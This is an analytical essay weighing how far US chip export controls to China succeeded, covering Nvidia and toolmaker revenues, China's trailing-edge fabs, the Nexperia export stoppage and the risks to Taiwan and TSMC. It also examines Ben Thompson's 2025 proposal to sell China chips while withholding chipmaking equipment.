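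The three-month gap doesn't prove that the controls failed, partly because it is easier to follow than to lead. Chinese developers can read published research, study open models and train their own models on the answers of American ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Kimi's developer Moonshot, of training on millions of exchanges with its model Claude. A laboratory that learns this way can stay a few months behind with much less computing power, but it would have more trouble getting ahead.

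Benchmarks measure how good a company's best model is, but computing power also determines how many customers the company can serve, how many AI agents it can run at once and how many experiments its researchers can try. A country could be three months behind on a benchmark and years behind in how much AI it can use. Chinese companies also trained many of their models on A800s, H800s, smuggled chips or rented ones, so their results are weak evidence of how they would have done if the controls had worked as Washington intended. Without any controls, there might have been no gap, or China might have been ahead.

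The gap in computing power doesn't prove that the controls worked either. Nvidia's sales to American customers grew nearly fivefold in two years, mainly because American companies decided to spend enormous sums on AI. Chinese companies might not have matched that growth even with unrestricted access to the chips. In the 2024 financial year, they were already buying less than half as much as American customers, though Nvidia could sell them the A800 and H800 for most of that time. Beijing caused some of the later gap by holding back purchases of H200s that Washington had approved. The controls were meant to hold back Chinese AI, especially in the military, so a shortage of chips counts as success only if it does that.

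Thompson's medium-term prediction therefore looks about half right. The shortage he expected is real, and Chinese developers complain about it. But he predicted "significant" effects, and so far the best Chinese models trail by only months. He wanted to wait until 2030 to judge because he expected the gap to keep widening. The growing multiple in Nvidia's sales supports that expectation, but the gap in models is narrowing, which counts against it.

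### What American firms lost

The controls didn't hurt Nvidia's Chinese business at first. Under its older accounting method, which counted sales by billing location, Nvidia's revenue from China rose from $5.8 billion in the 2023 financial year to $17.1 billion in 2025, according to Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. Counted by customers' headquarters, the 2025 figure is $25.0 billion, so Chinese customers had nearly $8 billion of products billed elsewhere, some of them presumably for data centres abroad. Chinese companies wanted AI chips badly enough to buy slower ones, and they had good reason to buy before the next rule came out.

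Nvidia's sales of data-centre chips to China fell later. The company shipped $4.6 billion of chips from its restricted line there in the three months to April 2025 and none in the same months of 2026. Such sales made up about 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the nine months to October 2026.

If Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers had grown as fast as its American sales after the 2024 financial year, they would have reached about $58 billion in 2026, $39 billion more than they did. That gap almost certainly overstates what the controls cost Nvidia, because the company couldn't make enough chips to meet demand and could sell other customers many of the chips China didn't get. The January 2026 rule is based on the same scarcity, since it requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't take chips or factory capacity from American customers. Nvidia earned $115.8 billion in the quarter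 to October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, with hardly any revenue from China.

American toolmakers benefited from the controls for a while. Applied Materials made 28 percent of its sales in China in its 2022 financial year and 27 percent in 2023. The share jumped to 37 percent in 2024, when Chinese sales passed $10 billion, and fell back to 30 percent in 2025. Lam Research's share went from 31 percent to 26, then 42, then 34 over the same years. Chinese fabs were stocking up on the machines they could still buy, many of them for older chips, so some of that revenue probably came from purchases they would otherwise have made later.

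Market share is a better test of Thompson's long-run fear than revenue. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market, once about 95 percent, had fallen to zero. That was nearly true, except for smuggled chips. Huawei and Cambricon have taken most of what Nvidia lost.

Critics had warned of something like this from the beginning. In *The Illusion of Controls* (Foreign Affairs, December 2022), Sarah Bauerle Danzman and Emily Kilcrease argued that the United States couldn't contain China's technology by acting alone, because if allied countries kept selling, American firms would lose customers while China still got what it needed. Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, the former BIS official, defended the rules the same month in *The Right Time for Chip Export Controls*. They argued that Washington was right not to wait for its allies and that China had set out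 to replace American suppliers long before the rules existed.

The critics were right that the controls needed allies, and Washington evidently agreed, since within months it had persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of their own chipmaking tools. But Chinese companies, rather than foreign rivals, took Nvidia's place in China. This supports Rasser and Wolf's point that Beijing already wanted a domestic industry, but it also supports Thompson's. Beijing had wanted that industry for years, yet Chinese companies kept buying from Nvidia because its chips were better and available. The controls gave those companies a commercial reason to do what their government had been asking. When Washington offered the H200 in 2026, Beijing was able to discourage purchases partly because the controls had given Huawei and Cambricon three years to grow.

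So the United States has lost much of a very large market, and both governments contributed to the loss. Thompson's bigger worry was that Chinese firms would eventually undercut American ones around the world, which he suggested in 2023 might take 20 years. Nvidia describes one way this could start. Developers everywhere are adopting open AI models, and if they come to run them mainly on competitors' chips, demand for Nvidia's could fall. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and their developers have good reason to make them work well on Huawei's hardware. For now, though, Huawei can barely supply China, and Nvidia's main problem elsewhere is getting enough chips made.

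## Trailing-edge chips and the danger to Taiwan

Thompson thinks the controls made Taiwan less safe, and his argument depends on cheap, ordinary chips as well as advanced ones. In his Stratechery essay it runs roughly like this:

1. The rules spare trailing-edge chips, so China will keep building fabs that make them.
2. The United States makes few of these chips, and nobody has a commercial reason to build more American capacity while Taiwan's old, paid-off fabs are running.
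3. A war over Taiwan would destroy TSMC. The United States could partly make up for the loss of advanced chips, because Intel is only three to five years behind, but old chips would be much harder to replace.
4. China used to have a good reason to keep TSMC intact, because it needed TSMC's best chips. The rules took that reason away.
5. China therefore has less to lose if TSMC is destroyed, while the United States has a great deal to lose, so TSMC becomes a more tempting target.

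Only the fourth step depends entirely on the controls. China was building old-node fabs well before October 2022, and American firms had stopped building them long before that. If the fourth step fails, the United States still has a real weakness, but the controls didn't create it.

Thompson's market shares for 2019 are data. For 2022 he was guessing, as his wording makes clear.

| Chips | 2019 | Thompson's guess for 2022 |
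|---|---|---|
| China, above 45 nm | 23% | "probably over 35%" |
| China, 28 to 45 nm | 19% | "probably approaching 30%" |
| US, above 45 nm | 9% | "likely lower" |
| US, 28 to 45 nm | 6% | "likely lower" |

### China's share of older chips

The guesses for China were perhaps slightly high. The research firm TrendForce put China's share of older-node capacity at 29 percent in 2023 and expected it to reach 33 percent by 2027, with Taiwan's share falling from 49 percent to 42, according to TechPowerUp's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023). The US government expects China's share to grow much faster, to about half of world capacity by 2029, according to a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation on China's Targeting of the Semiconductor Industry* (2024). The government's figure covers only logic chips, which may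 explain part of the difference.

Chinese foundries account for nearly 70 percent of new 300 mm wafer capacity for older nodes, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs Set Stage* (2026). TSMC plans to cut its own older-node capacity over the next one to three years. Taiwanese foundries are also moving old production lines to the power chips that AI servers need, and raising prices. Customers who want display drivers or camera sensors are turning to Chinese foundries instead. Thompson had pictured TSMC running its old fabs more or less forever, but it is now choosing to give up some of that business.

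American companies often don't know how many Chinese chips they use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) surveyed a sample of them in 2024 for its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*. According to Kharon's *BIS Report*, more than two-thirds of their products probably contained older chips made in China, and only 17 percent of the companies that use chips could confirm that their products didn't.

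This dependence gives China leverage only if China can stop the supply, buyers can't replace it in time, and the stoppage hurts them more than it hurts China. The law firm Troutman (2024) read the survey as evidence of a different problem, in which subsidised Chinese chips drive competitors out of business. The two problems are connected because buyers have no other supplier once the competitors have closed.

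### The trade investigation

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation of China's older chips in December 2024. The American chip industry's trade association supported the case, arguing in its submission that Chinese capacity was growing faster than world demand and displacing investment elsewhere (SIA, 2025). The association's members compete with Chinese fabs, so they had an interest in the outcome. By 2026, many older production lines were nearly full.

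USTR ruled against China a year later. Its *Notice of Action* (2025) says that China had issued more than 100 industrial plans for chips over 25 years, and that its last published targets were 56 percent of international sales and 80 percent of domestic sales. USTR found that this created dependencies that China could exploit. It cited restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony as evidence that China was willing to do so. These are minerals, and the notice gives no example of China withholding finished chips.

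The penalty was a new tariff on top of an existing 50 percent one. The new tariff is zero percent until 23 June 2027, when it will rise to a rate that USTR has yet to announce. Sheppard Mullin points out in *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?* that this lets President Trump adjust the rate in response to the expiry of his trade truce with Beijing. The tariff applies only to chips, wafers and similar components. It doesn't cover Chinese chips inside finished products such as Chinese washing machines, although USTR had set out to examine chips in finished products too.

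### Nexperia

The notice doesn't mention the clearest case of China withholding chips, which had happened two months earlier. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other cheap, simple parts. A car may contain hundreds of them. Washington had put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The next day the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared the company's technology would leave Europe. A Dutch court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive.

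On 4 October, China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but sends about 70 percent of the resulting chips to China for packaging, so the ban stopped most of its supply. Honda halted a factory in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. Carmakers could buy similar parts elsewhere, but they must first test and approve them, which takes months.

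China began to allow exports again in November, after Trump met Xi Jinping. Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year, and the Dutch government suspended its order.

China's leverage worked within weeks. China used it mainly to retaliate for the Dutch order, so the case is weak evidence that American controls provoke such retaliation. The leverage came from China's control over the packaging of European wafers, a stage of production that Thompson's market shares leave out, and not from building trailing-edge fabs. The Chinese plant also depended on Nexperia's Dutch head office for wafers, and had to look for other suppliers when the head office stopped sending them. Subsidies for American fabs wouldn't have prevented the stoppage unless someone had also built packaging plants outside China.

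### Does China still need TSMC?

The October 2022 rules don't cut China off from TSMC as completely as Thompson suggests when he asks what use the company is to China if it can't have the best chips. They stop TSMC from making powerful AI chips for Chinese customers, and earlier rules stop it from supplying Huawei, but other Chinese companies can still order advanced phone processors. Xiaomi launched one in May 2025 that TSMC makes at 3 nm. TSMC's sales of older chips to China have also kept growing, according to International Intrigue's *Will the world's top chipmaker defy the sceptics?*. China would therefore still lose a lot if TSMC's fabs were destroyed.

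The United States now needs TSMC more than it did, because American AI companies run almost entirely on chips that TSMC makes. The balance has therefore shifted in the direction Thompson feared, though the AI boom contributed at least as much as the controls.

In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) argue that TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers helps deter China from invading Taiwan, and that the usual idea of a silicon shield misidentifies the deterrent. If TSMC could make advanced chips alone, they write, China would have a reason to invade, because it could seize the fabs and run them. In their view, China couldn't run them after an invasion because it would lose access to the ASML machines, American design software and Japanese chemicals they need. They compare this interdependence to the testudo, the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

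The article draws on their study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). The study covers every international crisis and whether each escalated, and uses qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to accompany an outcome. It finds that trade in goods with complex international supply chains on the whole makes peace more likely, and uses chips and Taiwan as a detailed example. The method can show which conditions occurred together in past crises, but it can't measure how much ASML's machines reduce the chance of a war over Taiwan.

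Their argument also doesn't address Thompson's main fear. Dependence on foreign suppliers makes TSMC worthless to a conqueror who wants to use it. But Thompson worries that China will want to destroy TSMC to deny its chips to the United States, and China could do that with a missile.

Still, Pham and Scholten reach a similar view of the controls. They argue that every restriction gives China more reason to replace its foreign suppliers, and that once it has replaced them, it will lose less by going to war. They prefer narrow controls on technology with direct military uses, and they want those controls to have expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. They concede that someone who thinks the danger is mostly in the next few years might reasonably prefer to keep the technological lead, especially as China is unlikely to have a working EUV machine before 2030.

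The political scientist Dale Copeland's theory of trade and war makes the controls look even more dangerous. He argues that trade discourages war only while leaders expect the trade to continue. A country that depends heavily on imports and expects to lose them may decide to fight while it can. The standard example is Japan in 1941, after the United States cut off its oil. On this view, the controls could give China a reason to attack as well as remove a reason for restraint.

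One important weakness in the comparison with Japan is that Japan could capture oil fields in Southeast Asia and pump the oil, but China couldn't capture TSMC and keep making advanced chips. Copeland's theory also emphasizes what Beijing expects to happen next, and US policy has changed so often that Beijing could expect almost anything.

Other scholars see possible benefits in cutting ties. *Economic Decoupling as a Readiness Signaling Device* (2026) uses a game-theory model to study decoupling as a deterrent, since reducing dependence on a rival can signal that a country is ready for a conflict. Even CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026) accepts that dependence creates weaknesses that others can exploit, citing Europe's reliance on Russian gas.

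### Chris Miller's case against waiting

If dependence on foreign chips restrains China, the United States could have held back the controls and threatened to impose them if China moved against Taiwan. The economics writer Noah Smith had expected it to do so, and he raised this with Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, in Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*.

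Miller gave three reasons for acting immediately. Washington was worried about Taiwan over the coming decade and had few other ways to slow China's military progress in that time. Chinese chipmakers, such as the memory company YMTC, were advancing quickly with imported tools, so the threat of export controls would have lost force as the companies improved. And the threat of sanctions had just failed to stop Russia from invading Ukraine.

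Russia's invasion of Ukraine is also a problem for Thompson's argument. Russia was selling enormous amounts of energy to Europe when it invaded, so a profitable relationship isn't always enough to keep the peace. But Russia could sell much of its oil to other buyers, whereas no other company makes the chips that TSMC makes.

Miller also rejected the idea that the controls made China seek independence, because Xi had been calling for it since at least 2014. He said nobody had explained why Chinese policy would now work better than before. One explanation, at least for AI chips, is that the controls pushed Nvidia's Chinese customers towards Huawei.

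### Taiwan since 2022

China has increased its military pressure on Taiwan since the essay came out. Taiwan's defence ministry counted about 1,700 Chinese military aircraft in its air defence zone in 2022 and more than 3,000 in 2024. China held large exercises around the island in April 2023, in May and October 2024, and in April and December 2025.

It is hard to link any of this to the chip rules. Beijing's complaints were about sovereignty, and the exercises that began the current pattern took place in August 2022, two months before the rules, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. Later exercises followed a Taiwanese president's inauguration, speeches in Taipei and an American arms package of about $11 billion.

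American officials also date China's military build-up to before the controls. In 2021 the admiral in charge of US forces in the Pacific told the Senate that China might try to take Taiwan within six years. The Pentagon's December 2025 report said that China expected to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. But in March 2026 the US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders had no current plan to invade in 2027 and no fixed timetable.

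Thompson's claim could still be true. Dependence on TSMC would be one consideration among many in Beijing, and reducing it could raise the risk of war slightly without any visible change in China's exercises or public statements. But the record suggests that chips matter less to China's decisions about Taiwan than Thompson's essay implies, though they matter a great deal to other countries' decisions. In January, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a blockade of Taiwan or the destruction of its chip capacity would be "an economic apocalypse" (quoted in Thornhill 2026).

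### Making chips in the United States

The United States now makes some of the most advanced chips at home. TSMC began producing 4 nm chips in Arizona in late 2024. Intel brought a 2 nm-class processor to market in early 2026, before TSMC's first 2 nm product, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle* (Yee, 2026) describes an agreement in which Taiwanese firms pledged at least $250 billion of investment in return for lower tariffs.

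Thompson's estimate that Intel was three to five years behind looks too pessimistic if judged by node alone, but volume and customers matter more. In January 2026, in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, he explained that moving a chip to a new foundry takes years, so designers stay with TSMC even when they can't get enough chips. He added that TSMC still had to send its Arizona chips back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. As long as it does, the Arizona factory offers little protection against a blockade of Taiwan.

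Pham and Scholten see a danger in going much further, because the United States would have less reason to defend Taiwan if it could do without the island's fabs. They approve of TSMC's Arizona plant because it spreads the risk while leaving both sides dependent on the wider network, but they oppose any attempt to move the whole supply chain to the United States.

### Thompson's 2025 proposal

In February 2025 Thompson turned his worry into a plan, in Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*. He warned readers that he found some of the ideas distasteful or even dangerous. The plan had four main parts:

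- Let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips, and let them, including Huawei, make their own designs at TSMC.
- Close the loopholes in the controls on chipmaking equipment.
- Subsidise trailing-edge fabs in the United States.
- Find customers for Intel's foundry, for instance by subsidising Nvidia chips made there.

Most of this follows from the 2022 argument. If China is less dangerous when it depends on TSMC, the United States should sell it chips but withhold the equipment to make them. SMIC would lose both equipment and orders, and Huawei would go back to TSMC if it could. American trailing-edge fabs would remove the other half of the danger, because destroying TSMC would no longer cut the United States off from basic chips.

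Thompson also made a new argument, that the chip ban would become more dangerous the better it worked. China has been willing to wait because its position improves each year. But if the United States were about to develop AI that gave it a decisive military advantage, and China couldn't get the chips to match it, waiting would no longer make sense. China could then attack the fabs that the American lead depended on.

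This was a big change from October 2023, when Thompson considered the sale of Nvidia's slowed-down chips to China a real loophole because he thought AI was the military use Stratechery readers should worry about most. He had already mentioned that China might gain leverage from older chips, but he thought it was too late to reopen the question. By 2025, after DeepSeek, he accepted that his plan would "unleash China in terms of AI" and thought this was worth it. His view on equipment had hardly changed. He thought in 2023 that EUV machines were what mattered, though by 2025 he wanted to restrict other equipment too.

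The equipment ban is hard to reconcile with his 2022 essay, in which he saw good reason to leave China's older fabs alone, for the sake of American consumers and toolmakers. A ban strict enough to cripple SMIC would probably hit those fabs too, since they use many of the same tools. In 2025 he acknowledged the lost revenue and called it a hard choice, but he didn't say where the chips would come from during the years it would take to build American trailing-edge fabs. He also overstated the shortage of American capacity by suggesting that GlobalFoundries would be all the United States had left. Texas Instruments makes large numbers of older chips in Texas, and each company had already won about $1.5 billion or more in federal subsidies.

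The main published objection concerns AI. An issue brief from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) contrasts Thompson with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose case for controls depends on his prediction that transformative AI will arrive within two or three years. If it does, limiting how much AI China can run in those years could matter more than any long-run effect on its chip industry. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling China advanced chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson replied in "TSMC Risk" that nuclear weapons never depended on factories within easy reach of the other side's missiles.

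His reply is strongest if the American lead becomes decisive and obvious to Beijing. That hasn't happened, since the best Chinese models are only a few months behind. Destroying TSMC would also leave the United States with all the chips it already had and start the war China had been putting off.

Another objection is that the plan comes too late. In December 2024 Thompson interviewed Gregory Allen, who had supported the original rules. According to the summary in Thompson's *SMIC* index, Allen thought the United States needed to accept that it had "already declared silicon war". Beijing's restrictions on buying the H200 support Allen's view. They were only a partial test of the plan, because the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip and Huawei still couldn't use TSMC. But Thompson was relying on Chinese buyers to choose the better chip, and their government can stop them.

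In "TSMC Risk", Thompson welcomed the H200 decision and repeated his view that Huawei should be able to use TSMC, while Chinese fabs should get no foreign equipment. He had become less hopeful that fear of war would persuade anyone to move production out of Taiwan, because companies rarely pay to insure against a disaster that may never come. He thought a shortage of AI chips was more likely to make them support Intel or Samsung, since TSMC was building too few fabs to meet demand.
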